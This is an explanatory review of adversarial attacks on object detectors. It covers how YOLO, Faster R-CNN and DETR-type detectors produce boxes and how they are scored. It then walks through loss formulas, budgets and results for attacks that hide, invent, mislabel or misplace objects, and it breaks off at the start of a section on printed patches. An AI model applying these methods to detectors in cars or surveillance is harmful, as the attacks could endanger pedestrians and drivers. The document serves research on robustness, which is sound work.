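# Adversarial attacks on object detectors: wrong detections, late detections, and how the two are compared

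## How an object detector works and how an image can be altered to mislead it

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names its kind. Cars, drones and surveillance systems run detectors on live video, so a detector has to be fast as well as accurate. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which first appeared in 2016. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), written by YOLO's current makers at the company Ultralytics, calls it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry.

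An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the detector's output wrong or late. Most of the research concerns wrong outputs, such as a missed pedestrian or a box where there is no object. Research on late outputs is newer. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first attack on the speed of a complete detection pipeline. Both kinds of attack act on the same few steps that turn a camera frame into the final boxes.

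### From camera frame to candidate boxes

YOLOv5, a version from 2020 that attack papers often use as their target, usually takes an input of 640 by 640 pixels. Detection code on Hugging Face shows a common way to fit an image to that size, called "letterboxing", which scales the image until it fits and then pads the borders. For a dashboard camera frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, this means scaling it to 640 by 360 and adding 140 blank rows above and 140 below.

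The network's backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the pixels into maps of visual features. Three detection heads process these maps at three scales, on grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. For each cell, they predict three candidate boxes, one from each of three preset shapes called anchors. Shapira and colleagues calculate that this gives 3 × (6,400 + 1,600 + 400) = 25,200 candidates.

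*Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLOv5 output in which each candidate is a row of 85 numbers. Four numbers give the box's position and size. One is the objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. The other 80 are class scores, one for each kind of object in COCO, the Microsoft photo collection on which most detectors are trained and compared.

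The number of candidates depends only on the input size, not on what is in the picture. An empty road and a crowded crossing both yield 25,200 candidates and require the same amount of computation. The letterboxing code has an option to pad only to the next multiple of 32 pixels, which would make the dashboard frame 640 by 384 pixels and reduce the count to 15,120.

Nearly all of these boxes are useless, and the next step discards them. The program multiplies each candidate's objectness by its highest class score and keeps the box if the result is above the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default. For example, it keeps a box with objectness 0.8 and a "car" score of 0.9, because the result is 0.72, and discards one with objectness 0.3 and a "car" score of 0.5, because the result is 0.15. Shapira and colleagues found that about 80 candidates passed on ordinary driving images.

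### Removing duplicates by hand

Eighty boxes still outnumber the objects in most street scenes, because neighbouring cells propose boxes for the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

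*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the procedure as a loop. The detector first sorts the boxes by score. It then moves the highest-scoring box to the output and deletes every remaining box whose IoU with that box exceeds a set limit. It repeats this with the remaining boxes until none are left. The usual limit for YOLOv5 is 0.45.

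Suppose a picture contains four cars, and consider five candidate boxes whose best class is "car". Boxes A, B and C are 100 by 100 pixels and sit at the same height in the picture, with their left edges at pixels 100, 110 and 170. Boxes D and E lie elsewhere and do not touch any other box.

| Box | What it covers | Score | IoU with A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the left car | 0.92 | – | kept |
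| B | the left car again | 0.85 | 0.82 | removed as a duplicate of A |
| C | the right car, partly behind the left one | 0.78 | 0.18 | kept |
| D | a hedge | 0.40 | 0 | kept |
| E | a distant car | 0.12 | 0 | discarded before NMS |

The detector first discards E, whose score is below the confidence threshold. A has the highest score, so it goes to the output. A and B share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, an IoU of 0.82, so the detector discards B. A and C share 3,000 pixels and together cover 17,000, an IoU of 0.18, so C stays in the list and enters the output next. D overlaps no other box and enters after C. The detector reports A, C and D.

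The false box on the hedge survived because NMS uses only coordinates and scores, not the image. Any false box survives if it scores above 0.25 and overlaps no neighbouring box by more than 0.45. NMS can also delete a correct box. If the right car had stood almost directly behind the left one, its box would have overlapped A by more than 0.45 and NMS would have deleted it.

The NMS code that Ultralytics publishes shifts box coordinates by a different large amount for each class, so that a person's box doesn't suppress a car's box. By default, it outputs at most 300 boxes per image. NMS is the step whose running time grows with the number of boxes that reach it, which makes it the natural target for attacks on speed.

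### Scoring a detector

An evaluator grades the result by comparing it with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. Suppose A overlaps the true box of its car with an IoU of 0.91, C with 0.62, and the discarded E with 0.72, while the fourth car has no candidate. An IoU of at least 0.5 commonly counts as a hit, so two of the three reported boxes are right. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, is 2/3. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 2/4.

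Papers on latency attacks often define recall differently. Shapira and colleagues measure the share of objects reported on the clean image that the detector still reports after the attack, so the clean image scores 100 percent by definition. If an attack on the example removed C and left A and D, recall in this sense would be 2/3, with the hedge counted as a success. Recall against the ground truth would be 1/4.

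Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds, so no single one has to be chosen. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the COCO method, in which evaluators add detections one by one, from the highest score down, and record precision and recall after each. They set the confidence threshold close to zero, so E is included again and the list runs A, C, D, E. Precision is 1 after A and C, falls to 2/3 after D, the hedge, and rises to 3/4 after E. Recall rises from 1/4 after A to 3/4 after E.

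The next step under COCO's rules is to find the best precision at each of 101 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, counting any result with that recall or higher. In the example, this gives 1 for the first 51 levels, 0.75 for the next 25 and 0 for the last 25, because the detector doesn't find the fourth car at any threshold. The average of these values, 0.69, is AP50, the AP for an IoU requirement of 0.50.

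The main COCO score repeats the calculation for ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. C stops counting as a hit at 0.65, E at 0.75 and A at 0.95, so the score of the same four boxes drops from 0.69 to 0.39. Averaging over all object classes then gives mean average precision (mAP), which COCO also calls "AP". The older PASCAL VOC benchmark has 20 classes, samples 11 recall levels and uses only the 0.5 requirement, so its scores are not comparable with COCO scores. On COCO, Jo and colleagues measured 45.2 percent for the medium-sized YOLOv5, and the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 percent.

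The mAP score is a limited measure of an attack because it describes a detector under test settings, which differ from the settings in use. For YOLOv5, Jo and colleagues list a confidence threshold of 0.001 and an NMS limit of 0.60 for measuring accuracy, but 0.25 and 0.45 for normal use. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) similarly criticizes AP for giving no guidance on which confidence threshold to use. A car acts on the boxes that pass one particular threshold, and mAP does not show how many of those are wrong.

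### Three kinds of detector

YOLOv5 is a one-stage detector. Such networks predict positions and classes together, in a single pass over the whole image, which makes them fast.

In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the best-known two-stage detector, one part of the network proposes a few hundred regions that may contain an object, and a second part classifies each region and corrects its outline.

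Transformer detectors go back to DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR outputs a fixed-size set of predictions all at once and needs neither anchors nor NMS. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction and teaches the network to label the rest "no object", so it learns not to produce duplicates.

YOLO has since adopted the one-to-one idea. By default, YOLO26 outputs at most 300 boxes and skips NMS. It also has an optional head that produces 8,400 candidates, needs NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. According to Jocher and colleagues, the model switches to this second head automatically when it is exported to software that lacks certain sorting operations, so YOLO26 may run NMS on some devices and not on others.

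### Altering the image

Training a detector means adjusting its weights until a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, becomes small. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list the usual parts of that loss: one for the class, one for objectness and one for the position of the box. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, typically to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a constrained optimisation:

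maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights, and δ the perturbation, or change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Typically, S allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget, though the size of a change can be measured in other ways. Without S, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole image.

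An attacker can use a different loss from the one used in training. For example, a loss that rewards low objectness scores can make objects vanish, and one that rewards high scores can create extra boxes. By changing the loss, the attacker can use the same mathematical method to cause either wrong or late detections.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from minimising; here the steps go uphill.) One step looks like this:

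x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇L shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attack moves each value a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 120, with a gradient that stays positive, goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

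PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, so they conjectured that other gradient-based methods would do no better. Their evidence comes from classifiers that assign one label to each small image. A detector is a harder case because it has thousands of interacting candidates, and the conjecture may not hold as well there.

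### What the attacker knows, and how far one perturbation reaches

PGD needs the gradient, which can only be computed with access to the model's weights. An attack with that access is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and justifies studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Black-box attackers have two main options. They can estimate the gradient by querying the model with many slightly different images, as *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains. They can also use a transfer attack, in which they run a white-box attack on a substitute model of their own and hope that the result also works on the target.

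A universal perturbation is a single fixed δ chosen to raise the average loss over many images. The attacker can add it to every frame of a video without computing anything new. Shapira and colleagues trained theirs on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others.

In tests by Shapira and colleagues, perturbations transferred to new images much more easily than to new models. One universal perturbation, trained on the small YOLOv5 model, caused about 19,200 candidates to reach NMS on that model. Only 10 reached it on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, so neither slowed down. A perturbation trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together still did not slow YOLOv3, and only one trained on all three models slowed all three. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to know which version the victim runs, but this holds only if the victim's model is among those the attacker trained on.

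Although the perturbation did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, they kept only 10 and 5 percent of their original detections, respectively. Attacks are usually sorted by the property they damage. An integrity attack aims to make the detector's output wrong, while an availability attack aims to make the system unusable or unable to answer in time. This attack is hard to classify that way because it was designed to delay one detector but removed most detections from two others.

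## Digital attacks that make a detector miss, invent, mislabel or misplace objects

A detector can miss an object, invent one where there is none, give an object the wrong class, or draw its box in the wrong place. Attackers can produce all four errors with PGD by changing the loss. In a digital attack, they edit the pixel values directly, usually across the whole picture, rather than putting a printed pattern in front of the camera as in a physical attack.

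### Four errors and the loss terms behind them

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, wrote out the terms of YOLOv3's training loss:

L = L_obj + λ₁ · L_noobj + λ₂ · L_loc + L_class

During training, each annotated object is assigned to one candidate box. L_obj sums −log C over these candidates, where C is the objectness score, so the loss is small when the scores are close to 1. L_noobj sums −log(1 − C) over all other candidates, whose scores should be close to 0. L_loc sums squared errors in the position and size of the boxes, and L_class measures errors in the class scores. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ weight their terms.

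| Error | What the detector does under attack | What the attack pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, or vanishing | outputs no box for an object it found on the clean image | objectness, downwards |
| Creating, or fabrication | outputs a box where there is no object | objectness, upwards |
| Mislabelling | outputs a box in the right place with the wrong class | class scores |
| Misplacing | outputs a box that overlaps its object too little to count as a hit | box regression (position and size) |

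Some detectors, such as DETR, have no objectness score. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker hides an object from these detectors by lowering the scores of the real classes and raising the background, or "no object", score.

Their survey lists hiding, creating and mislabelling as outcomes, and adds "random output" for attacks that aim for any error at all. It includes box regression as a target for attackers but does not list misplacing as a separate outcome, possibly because the usual scoring turns a misplaced box into two other errors. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels slides 34 pixels sideways, its IoU with the true box is 0.49. An evaluator who requires 0.5 then counts one false box and one missed object, although a car's software would still receive a warning that something is there.

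### Pushing one box across the threshold

A candidate box on a car might have an objectness of 0.6 and a "car" score of 0.9. Their product is 0.54, which is above YOLOv5's confidence threshold of 0.25. The network computes the objectness C from an unbounded number z, called a logit, by the formula C = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An objectness of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.41. If the class score stays at 0.9, the detector discards the box once C falls below 0.28, which happens when z falls below −0.96.

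To hide the car, the attacker takes steps that reduce −log(1 − C), the loss for a box that should be empty. Suppose each PGD step changes every pixel value by 2 and lowers z by 0.4, although in a real network the effect varies from step to step. The box's score then falls from 0.54 to 0.45, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.21, and the detector discards the box after the fourth step. The four steps use up a budget of 8 pixel levels.

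If the attacker reverses the sign of the step, the detector reports the same box again. One step returns the box's score to 0.28, above the threshold, and eight steps reach the opposite edge of the budget and raise the score to 0.79.

Creating a phantom box takes a larger increase in score. A candidate on empty road might have an objectness of 0.01, or z = −4.6. Four upward steps of 0.4 raise z only to −3.0, and even with a class score of 0.9, the product of objectness and class score is 0.04. However, the attacker can use other candidates. The derivative of −log(1 − C) with respect to z is C, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.6 contributes 60 times as much to the gradient as one with 0.01. An attack that raises this loss therefore begins with the candidates that already score highest.

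### Changing thousands of candidates together

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing one label, but a detector produces thousands of candidate boxes, many on the same object, so changing one may have no effect. In the earlier street example, NMS removed box B because it duplicated box A on the same car. If an attack lowers only A's score below the threshold, NMS keeps B and the detector still reports the car, with a score of 0.85.

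Mislabelling faces the same obstacle. If only A changes from "car" to "bus", it no longer suppresses B in an NMS step that compares boxes within each class, so the detector reports both a bus and a car. Creating a phantom box is easier in this respect, because only one candidate has to survive.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, linked the difficulty of attacking a detector to the number of possible boxes, which is on the order of K² for an image with K pixels. They also found a problem specific to two-stage detectors like Faster R-CNN. Even if an attack fools the second stage on every region proposed for the clean image, the altered image may lead the first stage to propose different regions, which the second stage then classifies correctly.

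### Attacks on region proposals

Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), deals with this by attacking more proposals than the detector would normally keep. While computing the attack, Xie and colleagues raised the overlap limit in the proposal stage's own NMS step from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any box that the detector might later propose is then within a few pixels of one already attacked.

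DAG assigns a wrong class to each class at random, for example "sheep" to every car in the image. It then minimises

L(x) = Σₙ [ f_true(x, tₙ) − f_wrong(x, tₙ) ]

where tₙ is the n-th proposal and f is a class score before the network converts it into a probability. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly.
2. Add up the gradients for these proposals only.
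3. Scale the sum so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5, and add it to the image.

The attack stops when no proposal is still correct, or after 150 rounds. The number of rounds limits the change to the image, but there is no fixed budget. On average, the attack needed 41 rounds against a Faster R-CNN with the VGG16 backbone and 47 against one with the smaller ZFNet.

On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG reduced the mAP of the VGG16 model from 69.1 to 5.9 percent and that of the ZFNet model from 58.7 to 3.6 percent. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, which kept the size of the changes but destroyed their pattern. The VGG16 model then scored 68.7 percent, almost as high as on clean images, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbations.

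DAG acts only on class scores. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, went one stage earlier, to the region proposal network itself. Their attack, RAP, minimises the sum of two losses:

L_label = Σⱼ mⱼ · log sⱼ

L_shape = Σⱼ mⱼ · [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

Here sⱼ is the score of proposal j, and mⱼ is 1 for proposals that score above 0.4 and overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1, and 0 for the rest. Reducing L_label makes the network less sure that these proposals contain objects. L_shape is the clearest example of an objective that misplaces objects. The four Δ values are the corrections that the network applies to a box's centre, width and height, and τ is an unrealistically large target of 100,000. The network should therefore draw the wrong box even if it still finds the object.

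With τ this large, the gradient of L_shape with respect to each correction is about −200,000, while the gradient of log s with respect to its logit is never more than 1. As the formula stands, the attack should therefore put far more weight on misplacing boxes than on hiding objects. The reported mAP figures are for the two losses together, so they don't show how many objects the detector missed and how many it gave a bad box.

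Li and colleagues kept the signal-to-noise ratio at 30 decibels or higher, which limits the typical change to about 8 brightness levels, and allowed up to 210 rounds. On 3,000 COCO images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP fell from 59.2 to 5.1 for Faster R-CNN with VGG16. The deeper ResNet-152 version was less affected, falling from 64.8 to 17.3.

Both attacks repeat their calculation for every image, which is slow for video. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, instead trained a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one in a single pass. Their attack, UEA, trains it with four losses:

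L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_size + L_DAG + w · L_feature

L_GAN comes from a second network that learns to tell altered images from clean ones, and pushes the generator towards natural-looking results. L_size penalises large changes, so UEA has a penalty where other attacks have a budget. L_DAG is DAG's objective. The new part is

L_feature = Σₘ ‖ Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ) ‖₂

where Xₘ is the feature map in layer m of the backbone, Rₘ is a fixed random map, and ∘ means multiplication position by position. The weights Aₘ are large where many region proposals overlap. The generator thus learns to turn the features of objects into something close to noise.

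L_feature makes use of the fact that different detectors often share a backbone. Wei and colleagues trained UEA against Faster R-CNN and also tested it on SSD300, a one-stage detector with the same VGG16 backbone. On PASCAL VOC, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70 to 5 percent and SSD300's from 68 to 20 percent. DAG lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by the same amount but left SSD300's at 64 percent. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG.

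### Choosing the error: the TOG attacks

DAG, RAP and UEA all need region proposals, so an attacker can't compute them directly on one-stage detectors such as YOLO. They also offer little control over which error results. The TOG family (Targeted Objectness Gradient) removes both limits by using only the detector's ordinary loss. In a fuller paper three months after their first report, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, wrote four variants as versions of one PGD step:

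Hiding: x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign( ∇L_objectness(x(t), ∅) ) ]

Creating: x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L_objectness(x(t), ∅) ) ]

Mislabelling: x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign( ∇L(x(t), O*) ) ]

Untargeted: x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), O) ) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for a picture with no objects in it. The hiding attack changes the image to push the detector towards reporting no objects, and the creating attack pushes it away from that answer. As with the single box above, the two attacks differ only by a sign. O is the correct list of objects, and O* is the same list with labels chosen by the attacker. In one example, O* relabels a stop sign as an umbrella, and the detector still finds the car next to it. The untargeted attack raises the whole loss without aiming for a particular error.

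The April report used the whole loss for the hiding and creating attacks too. This makes no difference for hiding on YOLOv3, because with an empty target every candidate counts as having no object, so only L_noobj remains. It does matter for creating, where the April version raised the whole loss measured against the clean detections, which is nearly the same as the later untargeted attack. When Chow and colleagues switched to objectness alone, SSD300's mAP under the creating attack was 0.57, compared with 7.34 in the April report.

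All variants used a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 out of 255 pixel levels, and ten steps of about 2 levels each. The mAP results on PASCAL VOC, in percent, were:

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Hiding | Creating | Mislabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2.80 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 1.44 |
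| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 1.44 |

On COCO, the untargeted attack lowered YOLOv3's score from 54.16 to 3.52. Because these scores don't show how the detectors failed, Chow and colleagues also counted the detected objects. At every confidence threshold they tried, the hiding attack sharply reduced the count, the creating attack sharply increased it, and the mislabelling attack left it almost unchanged.

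Attackers have less control over the label than one might infer from these mAP figures. When the attacker targeted the class that the detector scored as least likely, nearly every object received a wrong label, but fewer than 80 percent received the targeted one. Targeting the most likely wrong class succeeded more often.

Chow and colleagues also trained a universal version of the hiding attack on 12,800 images. Training took eight hours for YOLOv3, and adding the resulting perturbation to a new image then took about a thousandth of a second. The universal attack was much weaker than one computed separately for each image. On PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 still reached 14.16 percent mAP under the attack, and SSD512, a higher-resolution SSD, reached 46.17 percent.

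Creating many boxes also increases the computation in NMS. Daedalus, a related attack that Nguyen and colleagues describe, uses a perturbation to shrink the boxes so that fewer overlap and more survive NMS, which makes it similar to the attacks on speed.

### How well the early results hold up

The original papers used different versions of the detectors and different limits on the perturbation. Chow and colleagues ran the four methods on one Faster R-CNN with a clean mAP of 67.37, which makes them easier to compare:

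| Attack | mAP under attack | Seconds per image, including detection | Largest pixel change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 |

TOG, which Chow and colleagues call the most powerful of the four attacks, leads DAG by less than one point. DAG changed about half as many pixels, and its largest change to any pixel was smaller. TOG's clearer advantages are that it is almost five times faster than DAG and also works on one-stage detectors.

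UEA did much worse here than in Wei and colleagues' own test, where Faster R-CNN fell to 5 percent. Image size explains much of the gap. The generator produces 300 by 300 pixel images, but this detector takes 600 by 600, so Chow and colleagues had to enlarge them. When they ran the detector at 300 by 300, it scored 3.86. The perturbation was also far from invisible in their measurements, although Wei and colleagues had described it as imperceptible.

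TOG was less effective when Nguyen and colleagues rewrote it for a different software framework and ran ten steps with a slightly larger budget, 10 out of 255. On COCO, the untargeted attack reduced the score of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from 58.1 to 25.8 percent, and the hiding attack reduced it only to 40.2. They caution that their version follows the paper's description and may differ from the original. The detector's weights were also different, so the gap may come from the code, the models or the step settings. The near-zero figures are therefore not a reliable guide to TOG's effect on any given detector.

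Some later tests run the attacks for more steps. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a more robust SSD, runs TOG for 50 steps and DAG for 100, so that every attack uses up its budget on every model. It also includes separate PGD attacks on the classification loss and the box-regression loss. The box-regression attack isolates misplacement, which mAP figures for RAP or untargeted TOG do not.

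### Attacks on transformer detectors

Between the backbone and the final predictions, DETR and its successors have an encoder, whose central operation is called attention. The encoder treats each position of the feature map as a token. For every pair of tokens t and s it computes a logit Z(t,s), and a function called softmax turns each row of logits into weights A(t,s) that add up to 1. The output for token t is then a weighted average over the whole image:

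o(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) · v(s)

where v(s) is the information at token s. In this way, a token on an elephant's ear can draw on tokens from the rest of the elephant.

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), presented in 2025 by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacks these detectors through their predictions. The "attention" in its name is a map that belongs to the attack. AFOG multiplies a perturbation P by this map A, pixel by pixel, and updates both at every step:

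x_adv = Π[ x + A ∘ P ]

P ← P + α_P · sign( ∂L/∂P )

A ← A + α_A · norm( ∂L/∂A )

The loss L is the sum of a box term and a class term, which both grow as the predictions on the altered image move away from those on the clean one. The function "norm" rescales the gradient but keeps the relative sizes of its entries, so some pixels gain weight faster than others.

With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, AFOG reduced DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.1 to 4.1 percent mAP on COCO. The learned map improved the attack by an average of 15.1 percent across the twelve transformers tested, and by at most 30.6 percent. Most of AFOG's strength therefore comes from ordinary PGD on the detector's predictions. The map may not help more because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so leaving the background unchanged does not allow a larger change to the object.

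AFOG also has a hiding variant, AFOG-V, which uses an empty picture as its target, as TOG does. Its creating variant, AFOG-F, pushes the detector to report all of its predictions with full confidence, including the many that normally fall below the threshold. For some models, the choice of variant matters more than the choice of method. On DETA, the most accurate detector in the test, accuracy fell from 62.9 percent to 25.6 percent under plain AFOG, 3.7 percent under AFOG-V and 4.3 percent under AFOG-F.

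Yahn and colleagues noticed that successful attacks disrupted the encoder's attention. By the eighth step, attention from a point on an elephant no longer covered the rest of the animal. In their failed attacks, the point remained linked to its object. The disruption was a side effect, since AFOG's loss has no term for the encoder.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, made the collapse itself the goal. Their attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens that lie inside detected boxes. It records the attention logits for these tokens, computes a corrupted version Z* of each row, and then searches for the perturbation that brings the real logits closest to it:

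minimise the average of ( Z(t,s)(x + δ) − Z*(t,s) )² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The average runs over the selected tokens t, all tokens s and all the encoder's parallel attention units, called heads. The objective contains no detection loss.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways to corrupt a row. The illustrative token attends to only four positions, and its logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The last two columns give the measured mAP for DETR-R50 and DINO, a newer DETR-type detector, here with the Swin-L backbone.

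| Corruption | Target logits | Resulting weights | DETR-R50 | DINO Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 4, 1, 0, −1 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion: make all equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reverse the order | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: move the peak to the least-attended position | −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
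| Permutation: shuffle | 1, −1, 4, 0 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.93, 0.02 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

The attacks again used a budget of 8/255, with ten steps. Random noise of the same size left DETR-R50 at 39.9. Because attacks with four quite different targets all degrade the detector, Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure rather than in any one way of corrupting it.

The attack works on the logits because softmax weakens the gradients that pass through it. When Jayasundara and colleagues ran dispersion on the weights instead, DETR-R50 kept 7.96 percent. The choice of encoder layer also affects the result. The last of the six layers, which feeds the decoder directly, gave 0.97, while the others gave between 2.57 and 7.36.

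DINO uses deformable attention, in which each token attends to a few learned positions instead of the whole image. The encoder-attention attack still applies because these positions also have weights. How it compares with AFOG depends on the model and the AFOG variant. The table below shows mAP on COCO, with the encoder-attention attack using dispersion in every case.

| Detector and backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Encoder attention |
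|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Jayasundara and colleagues call their attack the new state of the art, but they compare it only with plain AFOG. Their claim holds against all the AFOG variants on the two DETR models. On all six DINO models, however, the hiding variant that Yahn and colleagues had already published does more damage than dispersion. Re-ranking beats the hiding variant on Swin-L, 1.44 against 2.4, and might also beat it on the other five DINO models.

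The new attack also doesn't let the attacker choose the kind of error, whereas TOG and AFOG-V can be used specifically to make a detector miss objects. It scrambles the encoder's attention, and the resulting errors depend on how the decoder processes the encoder's output.

### Why attacks from convolutional detectors lose strength on transformers

DAG and RAP change the scores of region proposals, and UEA takes its class loss and feature weights from these proposals. DETR has no region proposals, so an attacker can't compute these attacks on it directly and has to transfer them from a convolutional detector.

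DAG, UEA and RAP transfer poorly to DETR-R50. In the comparison that Yahn and colleagues compiled, the detector's mAP fell from 42.1 percent to 28.6 under DAG, 28.5 under UEA and 24.7 under RAP, although these attacks had twice AFOG's perturbation budget and five times as many steps. AFOG lowered it to 4.1 percent, but with full access to DETR. The figures for the other three come from another paper, which used Faster R-CNN as the substitute model and gave the attacks no access to DETR. Much of the difference would therefore remain even if the attacks' objectives were equally good.

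Perturbations transfer poorly partly because each one follows the gradients of one particular network. Xie and colleagues saw this even within a single family of detectors, where DAG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN with ZFNet lowered the mAP of the VGG16 version only from 69.1 to 66.0. Transfer can also be weak between detectors that share a backbone. When Chow and colleagues computed untargeted TOG perturbations on a VGG16 Faster R-CNN and tested them on SSD300, which also uses VGG16, mAP fell only from 76.1 to 75.8. UEA transferred better in their tests, but they attribute this to its much larger changes to the image.

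The encoder probably adds to the difficulty. It combines information from across the image, so a token with distorted local features can still draw on the rest of its object. AFOG's failed cases are consistent with this because attention within the object was still intact.

However, transformers may not be much harder to attack with perturbations computed on other models than other detectors are. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well an attack called EBAD transfers among seven detectors, using 500 COCO images. Perturbations computed on the other six reduced DETR's mAP by an average of 7.9 percent of its clean value, which was in the middle of the range. The average reduction was 5.1 percent for YOLOv3 with its usual Darknet-53 backbone, 10.0 percent for Faster R-CNN and 11.1 percent for RetinaNet, another one-stage detector.

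Perturbations computed on one transformer work much better on another. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack, computed on DETR-R50, lowered the mAP of DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2 to 12.2, and AFOG lowered it to 17.8. When the perturbations were computed on DINO instead, their attack lowered DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1 to 12.4, and AFOG lowered it to 13.2. The two detectors share a backbone type and a common design, so this result is weak evidence for how well perturbations transfer between less closely related transformers.

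## Printed patches and other physical attacks on detection

Digital attacks require access to the image data inside the system. In a physical attack, the attacker only has to stick a print on a stop sign or wear it on a shirt, and the camera passes an ordinary photograph of it to the detector. Some physical attacks use a projector instead, including a few designed to delay the detector.

A physical attacker can't reach every pixel. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, write the altered image as

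x_adv = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ p

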